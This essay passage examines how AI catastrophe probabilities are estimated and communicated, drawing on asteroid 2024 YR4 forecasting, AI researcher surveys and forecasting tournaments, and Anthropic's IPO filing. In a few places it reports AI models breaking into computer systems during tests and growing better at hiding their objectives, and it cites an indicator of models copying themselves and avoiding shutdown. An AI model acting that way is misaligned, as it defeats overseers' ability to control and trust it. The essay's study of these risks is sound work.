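The asteroid had not changed course. Astronomers can't measure an orbit exactly, so they calculate a range of places where the asteroid could be on the day of the possible impact. Suppose that range is a line 1,000,000 km long, with every point equally likely, and the Earth covers 12,000 km of it. The chance of impact is 1.2%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If further observations shorten it to 100,000 km and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

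ESA (2025) warned of this on 29 January, three weeks before the peak. It wrote that an asteroid's impact probability "often rises at first before quickly dropping to zero", and repeated the point on 6 February when the estimate reached 1.8%. It also stated the risk as an "almost 99%" chance that the asteroid would pass safely. People in Maglio and Polman's experiments tended to expect a rising estimate to keep rising, and ESA's warning gave readers who might do the same an explanation before the estimate peaked.

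The warning seems to conflict with the rule that a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate should raise it now. It doesn't, because the likely rises are small and the unlikely fall is total. If one night's observations remove a tenth of the line, there is a nine-in-ten chance that the Earth is still on it and the estimate rises from 1.2% to 1.33%, and a one-in-ten chance that the estimate drops to zero:

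(0.9 × 1.33%) + (0.1 × 0%) = 1.2%.

By the same reasoning, at most 40% of asteroids correctly rated at 1.2% should ever reach 3%, so ESA was right to write "often" rather than "always".

Astronomers were also strict about what they accepted as evidence that an asteroid would miss the Earth. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the asteroid in old photographs. A set from 2016 covered the part of the sky where it would have been if it were on course to hit the Earth, and nobody could find it there. But the asteroid would have been barely bright enough to show up, and the photographs did not meet the published requirements for treating a non-detection as proof, so the astronomers did not use them to rule out an impact. Anthropic also has to decide whether finding no sign of severe misalignment in its models is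 evidence that there is none, and it has no comparable public test for deciding this.

### The Moon

In February 2025, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* ruled out a significant threat to Earth but put the chance of a lunar impact at 1.7%. By late March the asteroid was too faint for ground-based telescopes and would remain so until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed it in May. EarthSky reported that this observation raised the chance of a lunar impact from 3.8% to 4.3%.

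Webb found the asteroid again in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to follow the calculation. It describes where the asteroid will pass as a position along a line measured from the Earth. The old best estimate was 269,000 km, with a standard error of 23,000 km, and the asteroid would hit the Moon if it passed between 257,870 and 260,500 km. About 4% of a bell curve with that centre and width lies in that range.

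The Webb observations moved the best estimate to 280,610 km and cut the standard error to 720 km. The strip was now about 28 standard errors away, which ruled out a lunar impact. If the new estimate had fallen in the middle of the strip, the same observations would have raised the chance of a lunar impact from 4% to about 93%. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, and it has no chance of hitting the Earth for at least the next century.

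Even a clear, well-publicised correction doesn't reach everyone. NASA announced on 5 March 2026 that asteroid 2024 YR4 would not hit the Moon, and ESA published *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. On 28 September a news site still carried the headline *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon* (2026).

### Comparing the three

| | Reactor Safety Study | L'Aquila | 2024 YR4 |
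|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Yes, but the best-known comparison counted only early deaths | No, only "danger" | Yes, an impact on 22 December 2032 |
| Published method | Yes, but reviewers found it very hard to follow | No | Yes, and the observations were public too |
| Stated rule for updating | No, and the review followed complaints from Congress | No | Yes, new observations changed the estimate, and set thresholds triggered action |
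| Independent assessor | Partly, with an outside director but the AEC as sponsor | No, an official spoke for the experts | Yes, three centres made separate calculations |

The thresholds applied to asteroid 2024 YR4 were set before it was discovered, so nobody at ESA or NASA had to decide under pressure whether a 1.2% impact probability was alarming. A probability above 1% within 50 years, for an object probably wider than 50 metres, activated two international groups endorsed by the United Nations. ESA also kept a dated public list of updates, and an AI developer could publish a similar revision log. NASA's *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) reproduces a chart of how the probability might change as observations arrived, which Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory showed to the steering committee of the International Asteroid Warning Network on 4 February.

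The groups that made and checked these estimates were independent to different degrees. Rasmussen came from a university, but the AEC paid for his study, housed it and supplied the staff director who ran it from day to day. The AEC's own regulatory staff reviewed the study and agreed that the risk was "very low" (Muntzing, in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*). Lewis's group had more freedom, and Lewis wrote that the NRC's commissioners "never tried to influence us in any way". The three asteroid centres, at ESA, NASA and the Italian service NEODyS, relied on the same observations, so their separate calculations mainly protected against mistakes in method, and an error in the data could have misled them all. According to the abstracts in EPSC-DPS's *2024 YR4* (2025), they regularly compared results and looked for faulty measurements.

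METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fall between these arrangements, because METR depends on the company for access and has not published a rival estimate. As with the Reactor Safety Study, Anthropic's ratings reduce a long technical argument to a phrase or two for the public. The NRC's eventual remedy was to send out the criticism with every copy, which a developer could do with almost no effort.

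Three famous cases can't establish a general rule. They differ in much more than the four points in the table, and people remember them partly because of how they ended. The asteroid missed, so its forecasters look good. If it had been on course for a city, the estimated chance of impact would have climbed towards 100%, and some people would have blamed ESA for saying in January that the estimate would probably fall. L'Aquila might have been forgotten if the earthquake swarm had died away, as most do, but the reassurance would have been just as misleading.

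The asteroid's risk was also much easier to estimate, because its path follows well-understood physics and astronomers can check their forecasts against many earlier objects. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, noted that asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years, so one should reach a 1% estimated chance of impact about once in 50 years. No such base rate exists for loss of control of AI. Reactors are a closer comparison because people run them, but even Rasmussen's team could collect failure rates for pumps and valves.

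Publishing an estimate of AI risk may also change the risk, because AI development depends on people's decisions, whereas nothing ESA published could change the asteroid's orbit. If a developer warns of a 10% chance of losing control of AI by 2036 and governments respond with strict rules, the real chance may fall to 2%. Most likely, no loss of control will then occur, and critics will cite that as evidence that the warning was exaggerated.

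## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show about AI risk estimates

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the asteroid's orbit, so almost every published figure comes from asking people what they think. Researchers have surveyed thousands of AI scientists, paid forecasters to debate one another for months, and questioned the same panel year after year. The results bear on whether a developer has any number worth stating.

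### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Random groups of respondents each received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

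| Cause of the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14.3%, almost the same as in the last row of the table. The two highest answers account for 70% of the mean. If the researcher who answered 60% had answered 5% instead, the mean would be 8.8% and the median would still be 5%.

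The median is the middle researcher's estimate, and the mean is the probability to adopt if you trust every researcher equally. "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" fairly summarizes the median, but between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the risk at 10% or more.

The question about control is the closest to a statement about loss of control, but its results conflict with those in the first row. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general. Yet the control question's median was twice as high, and the 2022 survey found the same gap. Different people answered each question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

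Only 15% of the people contacted took part. Grace and her co-authors point out that being an expert in AI does not make someone an expert forecaster. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, which is compatible with either explanation.

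Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median risk estimates didn't change. These results can be consistent, since a danger can come closer without becoming more likely overall. The same pattern would also appear if many people write "5%" to mean "small but serious" and don't recalculate it when the news changes.

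These results are three years old, and more recent figures come from different groups answering different questions. In March 2026 the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Kestin and Soares adapted one of the 2023 questions for their Harvard audience and got a median about ten times that of the original question, even before the talk. They attribute the difference partly to the self-selected audience and partly to the wording of their question.

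### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a summary by Bridget Williams, the tournament had 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events a year or two ahead.

Three of the people behind the tournament had already explained why the format suits this subject badly. In Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they noted that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the distant one. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described their solution in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The organisers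 paid people for three things:

- explanations that their teammates voted the most useful
- accuracy on short-run questions, with money set aside for payment in 2024 and 2030
- predicting how other participants would answer the questions about 2100.

Participants forecast alone, then in teams with the same type of participant, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts. They earned nothing for their own estimates of the risk by 2100, which are the figures people quote.

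| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from a natural cause, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The experts and superforecasters agreed on the risk in the last row, where past impacts give a base rate, so the experts weren't simply gloomier about everything. The two groups disagreed most about risks with no base rate. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.25% to 12%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported only that the tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI "near 3 per cent". It omitted the superforecasters' figure, which is about an eighth of that.

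Debate did little to close the gap. The AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate went only from about twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger warned that news during those months might explain the change as well as persuasion could. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. They suspect that people sought evidence for what they already believed because nobody would ever prove them wrong on distant questions. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which supports this explanation.

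The institute then brought together 22 people with especially strong views on the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Some put it at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. Each spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thought they understood one another's arguments well by the end, but their estimates still didn't converge.

The sceptics and the worried group both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances of severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. That question covered a broader range of harms, including large falls in population, but much of the dispute was evidently about when the danger would arrive. A sceptic who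 gave a number without specifying the event or time window could honestly have said either 0.1% or 30%.

### Looking for the better forecasters

If one group were clearly better at forecasting, the public could give its estimates more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares superforecasters and experts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by late 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

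| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are closely related, so they are closer to one surprise than four. That is too little to conclude that the experts were also right about extinction. The experts did worse on some other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing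 trend.

The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. A developer therefore can't defend a low estimate by citing the superforecasters' record, or a high one by citing the experts' better forecasts about benchmarks. Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than selecting forecasters did, since the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

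Another test of good judgement is how well someone predicted other participants' answers, which should require understanding their arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who predicted best put the risk of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the 20% who predicted worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This is some evidence for lower estimates, but because most participants gave low numbers, someone with a low estimate could also have predicted well just by assuming that others agreed.

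### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The institute also found that the public's estimates depended heavily on how the question was asked. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The researchers then showed the same people examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

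The first answer is 600,000 times the second. For a population of eight billion, the first implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. No argument or evidence about AI changed between the two questions.

The test changed both the "1 in X" format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. The examples clearly mattered, though, because when the researchers removed the rarest ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger suggested that these people either are badly calibrated or just want to say the risk is very low. In the second case, they have no particular number in mind, and "2%" and "1 in 30 million" express the same opinion on different scales.

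Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. Their estimates would probably change less, because many have settled views and more practice with small probabilities. But the way a question is asked also affects AI researchers' answers. Grace and her co-authors asked some researchers for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and others for the probability that this would happen by a given year. The first method put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about automating all tasks and 2116 when it was about automating all occupations, though the two events are nearly the same.

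Someone who hears a percentage therefore needs to know how the speaker arrived at it. A person who has compared the risk with other rare events and still says 2% has made a much stronger claim than one who picked a small-sounding number. Karger cites Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction by AI and put the chance at about 15%. A developer could investigate what its staff's estimates mean by asking half the staff for percentages and the other half for odds.

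None of this shows that the tiny figure is right. As with Anthropic's August rating, the chance that the argument is flawed also matters. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) warns that this chance can be far larger than a very small estimate. Suppose an argument puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and a 1% risk of extinction if it is. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the original estimate.

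### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry professionals and superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers follow how each person's beliefs change, and may help them tell real updating from noise.

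The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It gives separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

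| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 it is more than twelvefold.

These conditional estimates show how someone's overall number can change while their view of the danger doesn't. Suppose that only these two scenarios are possible and that a person gives rapid progress a one-in-four chance. Their overall estimate for 2100 is

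(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 4%.

If forecasters conclude from new models that the chance of rapid progress is three in four, their risk estimate doubles from 4% to 8%. Anyone who saw only that change might think the forecasters had discovered a new way for AI to kill people.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%, while the public gave 35%. In 2022, however, superforecasters had thought extinction much less likely than experts did. A listener who knows only that a forecaster is "sceptical about AI risk" could easily assume that the forecaster also thinks a smaller disaster is unlikely.

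Most panel members have changed their views only gradually. In summer 2025, they first forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale that runs up to changes as large as the rise of humans. When 264 experts and superforecasters answered again nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

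AI has been improving faster than experts forecast. In the same survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, experts forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours.

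Mathematics gives a more striking example. In 2023, researchers thought AI would need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In August and September 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

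Murphy and colleagues noted that most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower AI progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence did. The leaders' view of the pace of progress now looks more accurate than it did then. That gives the public a reason to take seriously the leaders' predictions about what AI will be able to do, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of it.

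### How little a safe decade teaches

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.1%. The decade passes safely. The first forecaster had given this outcome a probability of 0.900 and the second 0.999, so it favours the second by

0.999 / 0.900 = 1.11 to 1.

If the forecasters repeated the same estimates every decade, the evidence would take 29 safe decades to reach 20 to 1.

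A safe decade is therefore a poor reason to mock the person who said 10%, or for a company to claim that its past releases prove the risk is tiny. It would be much stronger evidence against a forecast near 100%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. If that figure were for a single decade, surviving the decade would favour the 0.1% forecaster over him by about 100 to 1.

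Nearer events can also provide stronger evidence. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold and experts gave it 8.6%, so the win favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1. That one result is stronger evidence than twelve safe decades in the extinction example, but it is evidence about who understands AI progress, not about who is right on extinction.

### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable to use

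The case that Narayanan and Kapoor make in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* has four main premises, and the last three are familiar from the first section:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, so it must be able to explain any probability it relies on.
2. Extinction by AI has no suitable reference class.
3. No tested theory can supply the probability either.
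4. No track record can show whose personal judgement to trust.

They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the second premise is a matter of degree. Forecasters can treat Greece's possible exit from the eurozone as one of many failed negotiations, even though no country had ever left. People have compared AI to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these cases shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. On the third premise, they mention attempts to use the number of computations in a human brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Even if those estimates were sound, they wouldn't show whether people could control such AI.

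The tournament supports the fourth premise. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. Paying people to predict one another's answers may not help in the next tournament, because forecasters can now start from the published medians and adjust them slightly, which would make their estimates converge without anyone learning anything.

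Their further claim that the estimates are probably too high is weaker. They argue that people who believe AI is enormously powerful are more likely to go into AI research, and that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. But selection can bias the estimates in either direction. Karger said that three superforecasters had turned down the tournament because they thought the risks weren't real, and that some very worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to take part.

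Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong. This effect is real, but it isn't a bias, because the estimate with the best expected score is also the correct probability given what the forecaster believes. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, that estimate is the average, 0.505%, which is about 50 times the lower figure and half the higher one.

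Their conclusion is about governments, and they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. They want each forecast to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it, and they praise the tournament for providing one. A developer that gives only a percentage, or only the word "low", doesn't meet that standard.

### Decisions already imply a probability

Karger's main reply is that people who make decisions about AI rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower, even if the minister never states a number.

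This example also shows that a rough number can be enough. The median extinction estimates of the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight, but both were above 0.1%, so the minister wouldn't need to know which group was right. Karger recommends trying both figures in any calculation and being uncertain about the result if the answer changes. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead examines how high a risk society should accept in return for faster economic growth.

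Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because the stakes are so large that even a 1% guess seems to justify drastic measures. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example of this reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that would save more than eight million lives on average. But the 0.1 is a guess, and if the true figure is a thousandth of that, the average falls to about eight thousand lives. Gowers doesn't claim to know how likely extinction is, and he agreed to advise a new AI safety institute partly because he was so unsure how worried to be.

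Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied under their essay that such policies should also help if the risk is high, and that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The second objection is good, because that claim also depends on an untestable judgement about extinction.

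### Forecasts that can be scored

Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI milestones if the question measures something important. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. They agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

Narrow definitions can also exclude events that seem to qualify. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. The institute could exclude it without argument because it had fixed the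 rule in advance.

Conditional estimates can be scored too, but only if their condition comes true. Experts forecast that the FBI would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Only one of these figures can be checked against the official total.

In the institute's study of people with opposing views, even one of the best short-term indicators was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. One indicator was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the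 indicator. It is still worth publishing because a positive finding would raise their estimate tenfold, as long as nobody treats the lack of such a finding as proof of safety.

### What one p(doom) hides

Even a well-founded overall estimate would not show how the risk depends on what people do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for giving several conditional estimates (see the first section), adds that a single number may be self-fulfilling. If most pessimists think the world could prevent a disaster but won't, and everyone else assumes they mean it can't, high estimates could discourage people from acting to reduce the risk.

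Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why estimating the risk without intervention is harder for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, then consider how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only through human effort, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who excludes "safety work" therefore also has to decide which ordinary engineering to exclude.

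LEAP's two scenarios only partly solve this because they specify how fast AI progresses but leave each expert to guess how governments will respond. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed 10% of the world's population, and others didn't, so their risk estimates for the rapid-progress scenario rest on different assumptions.

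## How commercial interest and law affect what developers say

Careful forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so a developer can choose an estimate that suits its business without saying anything it knows to be false. Some people suspect companies of exaggerating the risk to make their products seem powerful and to encourage strict rules that rich companies can follow more easily than new rivals can. Others suspect companies of playing the risk down to protect sales and share prices.

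### Warnings as advertising

Anthropic responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A frightening forecast can help a company that presents itself as the careful supplier.

Several of the companies with the most to sell have played down AI's dangers, which is evidence against the claim that frightening forecasts sell AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". When an interviewer asked Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Both men had reasons to discourage regulation, so their dismissals are no more impartial than the warnings.

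The evidence on regulation is also mixed. California's heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so they burden Anthropic and OpenAI more than a start-up. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic opposed independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs, while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight. If so, the company was not using its warnings to get the toughest rules it could, though it may have wanted light ones.

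Coxon's case is the hardest for the advertising theory to explain. He left Anthropic after four months, and staff must stay six before any of their shares vest, Axios' *Scoop* reported. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and if warnings do advertise AI, his could have made those shares more valuable. But he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which seems an unlikely way to promote the company.

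### Warnings toned down

Coxon, who had worked at both companies, claims that executives use calmer words in the press than in private. This is one person's testimony, and it would be stronger if he had named someone or published a message. Dario Amodei's accusation that "for too long the industry lied" is consistent with Coxon's claim, but Amodei benefits from contrasting Anthropic with its rivals.

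Sam Altman's public writing became milder as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction, and the only specific downside it gave was disruption to jobs. He may have changed his mind, but the public can't tell from the two texts whether he did.

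The best evidence comes from METR, which had access to both the private and public versions of a document. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR read Anthropic's unredacted August risk report and thought the published version understated how much AI development had sped up. The motive is less clear. Anthropic said its redactions to a related METR assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so a company can understate a danger to protect its secrets as well as its share price.

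The two suspicions lead to different predictions:

| What to check | If companies exaggerate | If companies soften | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | Lower than public ones | Higher than public ones | Coxon's testimony and METR's comparison suggest softening |
| Wording where money is at stake | Strongest there | Weakest there | Anthropic's share prospectus is milder than its staff's posts |
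| Kinds of danger disclosed | Those that make the product look powerful | Few that embarrass the company | The prospectus includes both kinds |
| Rules supported | Those that hurt rivals more | As few binding rules as possible | Disputed |

A warning is also stronger evidence of sincerity when the speaker loses money by giving it. Suppose a worried researcher would warn the public 80% of the time, and an unworried one would do so 40% of the time because it helps the company. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the researcher was worried should raise it to 67% after hearing the warning. If researchers had to give up company shares to give the warning, and only 10% of unworried ones but still 80% of worried ones would do so, the figure should rise to 89%. The warning would still be evidence only of sincerity, since people can also give up shares for a mistaken belief.

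The size of the audience is much weaker evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in 2024, in which Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was more senior and made a similar complaint, but his post got 6.1 million views, while Coxon's got more than 100 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. He adds that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

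### Anthropic's stock market filing

The day after Coxon resigned, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was honest, the risk "better appear on their S-1", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). An S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public.

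In its filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. At 69,800 words, it is more than four times as long as Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

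Azhar's test is weak because a risk section protects the company that writes it. Investors who lose money can't easily complain about a danger they were told of, so lawyers tend to include everything. Knowing when Anthropic added the phrase would be more revealing. The company submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) quoted the phrase on 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post. SEC rules require companies to publish such drafts before marketing the shares, so readers can check whether the June draft included the warning.

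None of the passages on catastrophe that Nolan and Mills quote gives a likelihood. When Nolan wanted one, she took Amodei's 10% to 25% from outside the filing. The difference from what staff have said is clear on three subjects:

| Subject | In the filing | From staff |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI "could" pose existential risks | Evan Hubinger puts it above 10% within a decade |
| Keeping AI under control | Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" | Hubinger wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
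| Who is worried | The concern exists "within our organization" | Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice". He thought Anthropic was trying to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

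He is right about the tone, but Anthropic disclosed a good deal that a company wouldn't put in an advertisement. It said that four of its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and that its models have become better at hiding their objectives. It also warned that as they do more of the work, it "may lose visibility" over processes that could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control", in the words Zinner quotes. That last warning comes close to describing loss of control, but Anthropic again gave no likelihood.

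Investors and the public also need different things from such a document. An investor would see a 10% chance of losing everything within ten years as an ordinary risk for a young technology company, but for the public, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, a commentary site, similarly argued that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial.

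### Three versions in fifteen days

Anthropic amended the filing twice in the next fifteen days. The first mainly added third-quarter financial results (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But both amendments also changed the risk factors on the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI itself. Zinner compares the wording of all three versions.

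| Filed | On noticing a speed-up | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic "may not identify" one until afterwards | No warning that it was close |
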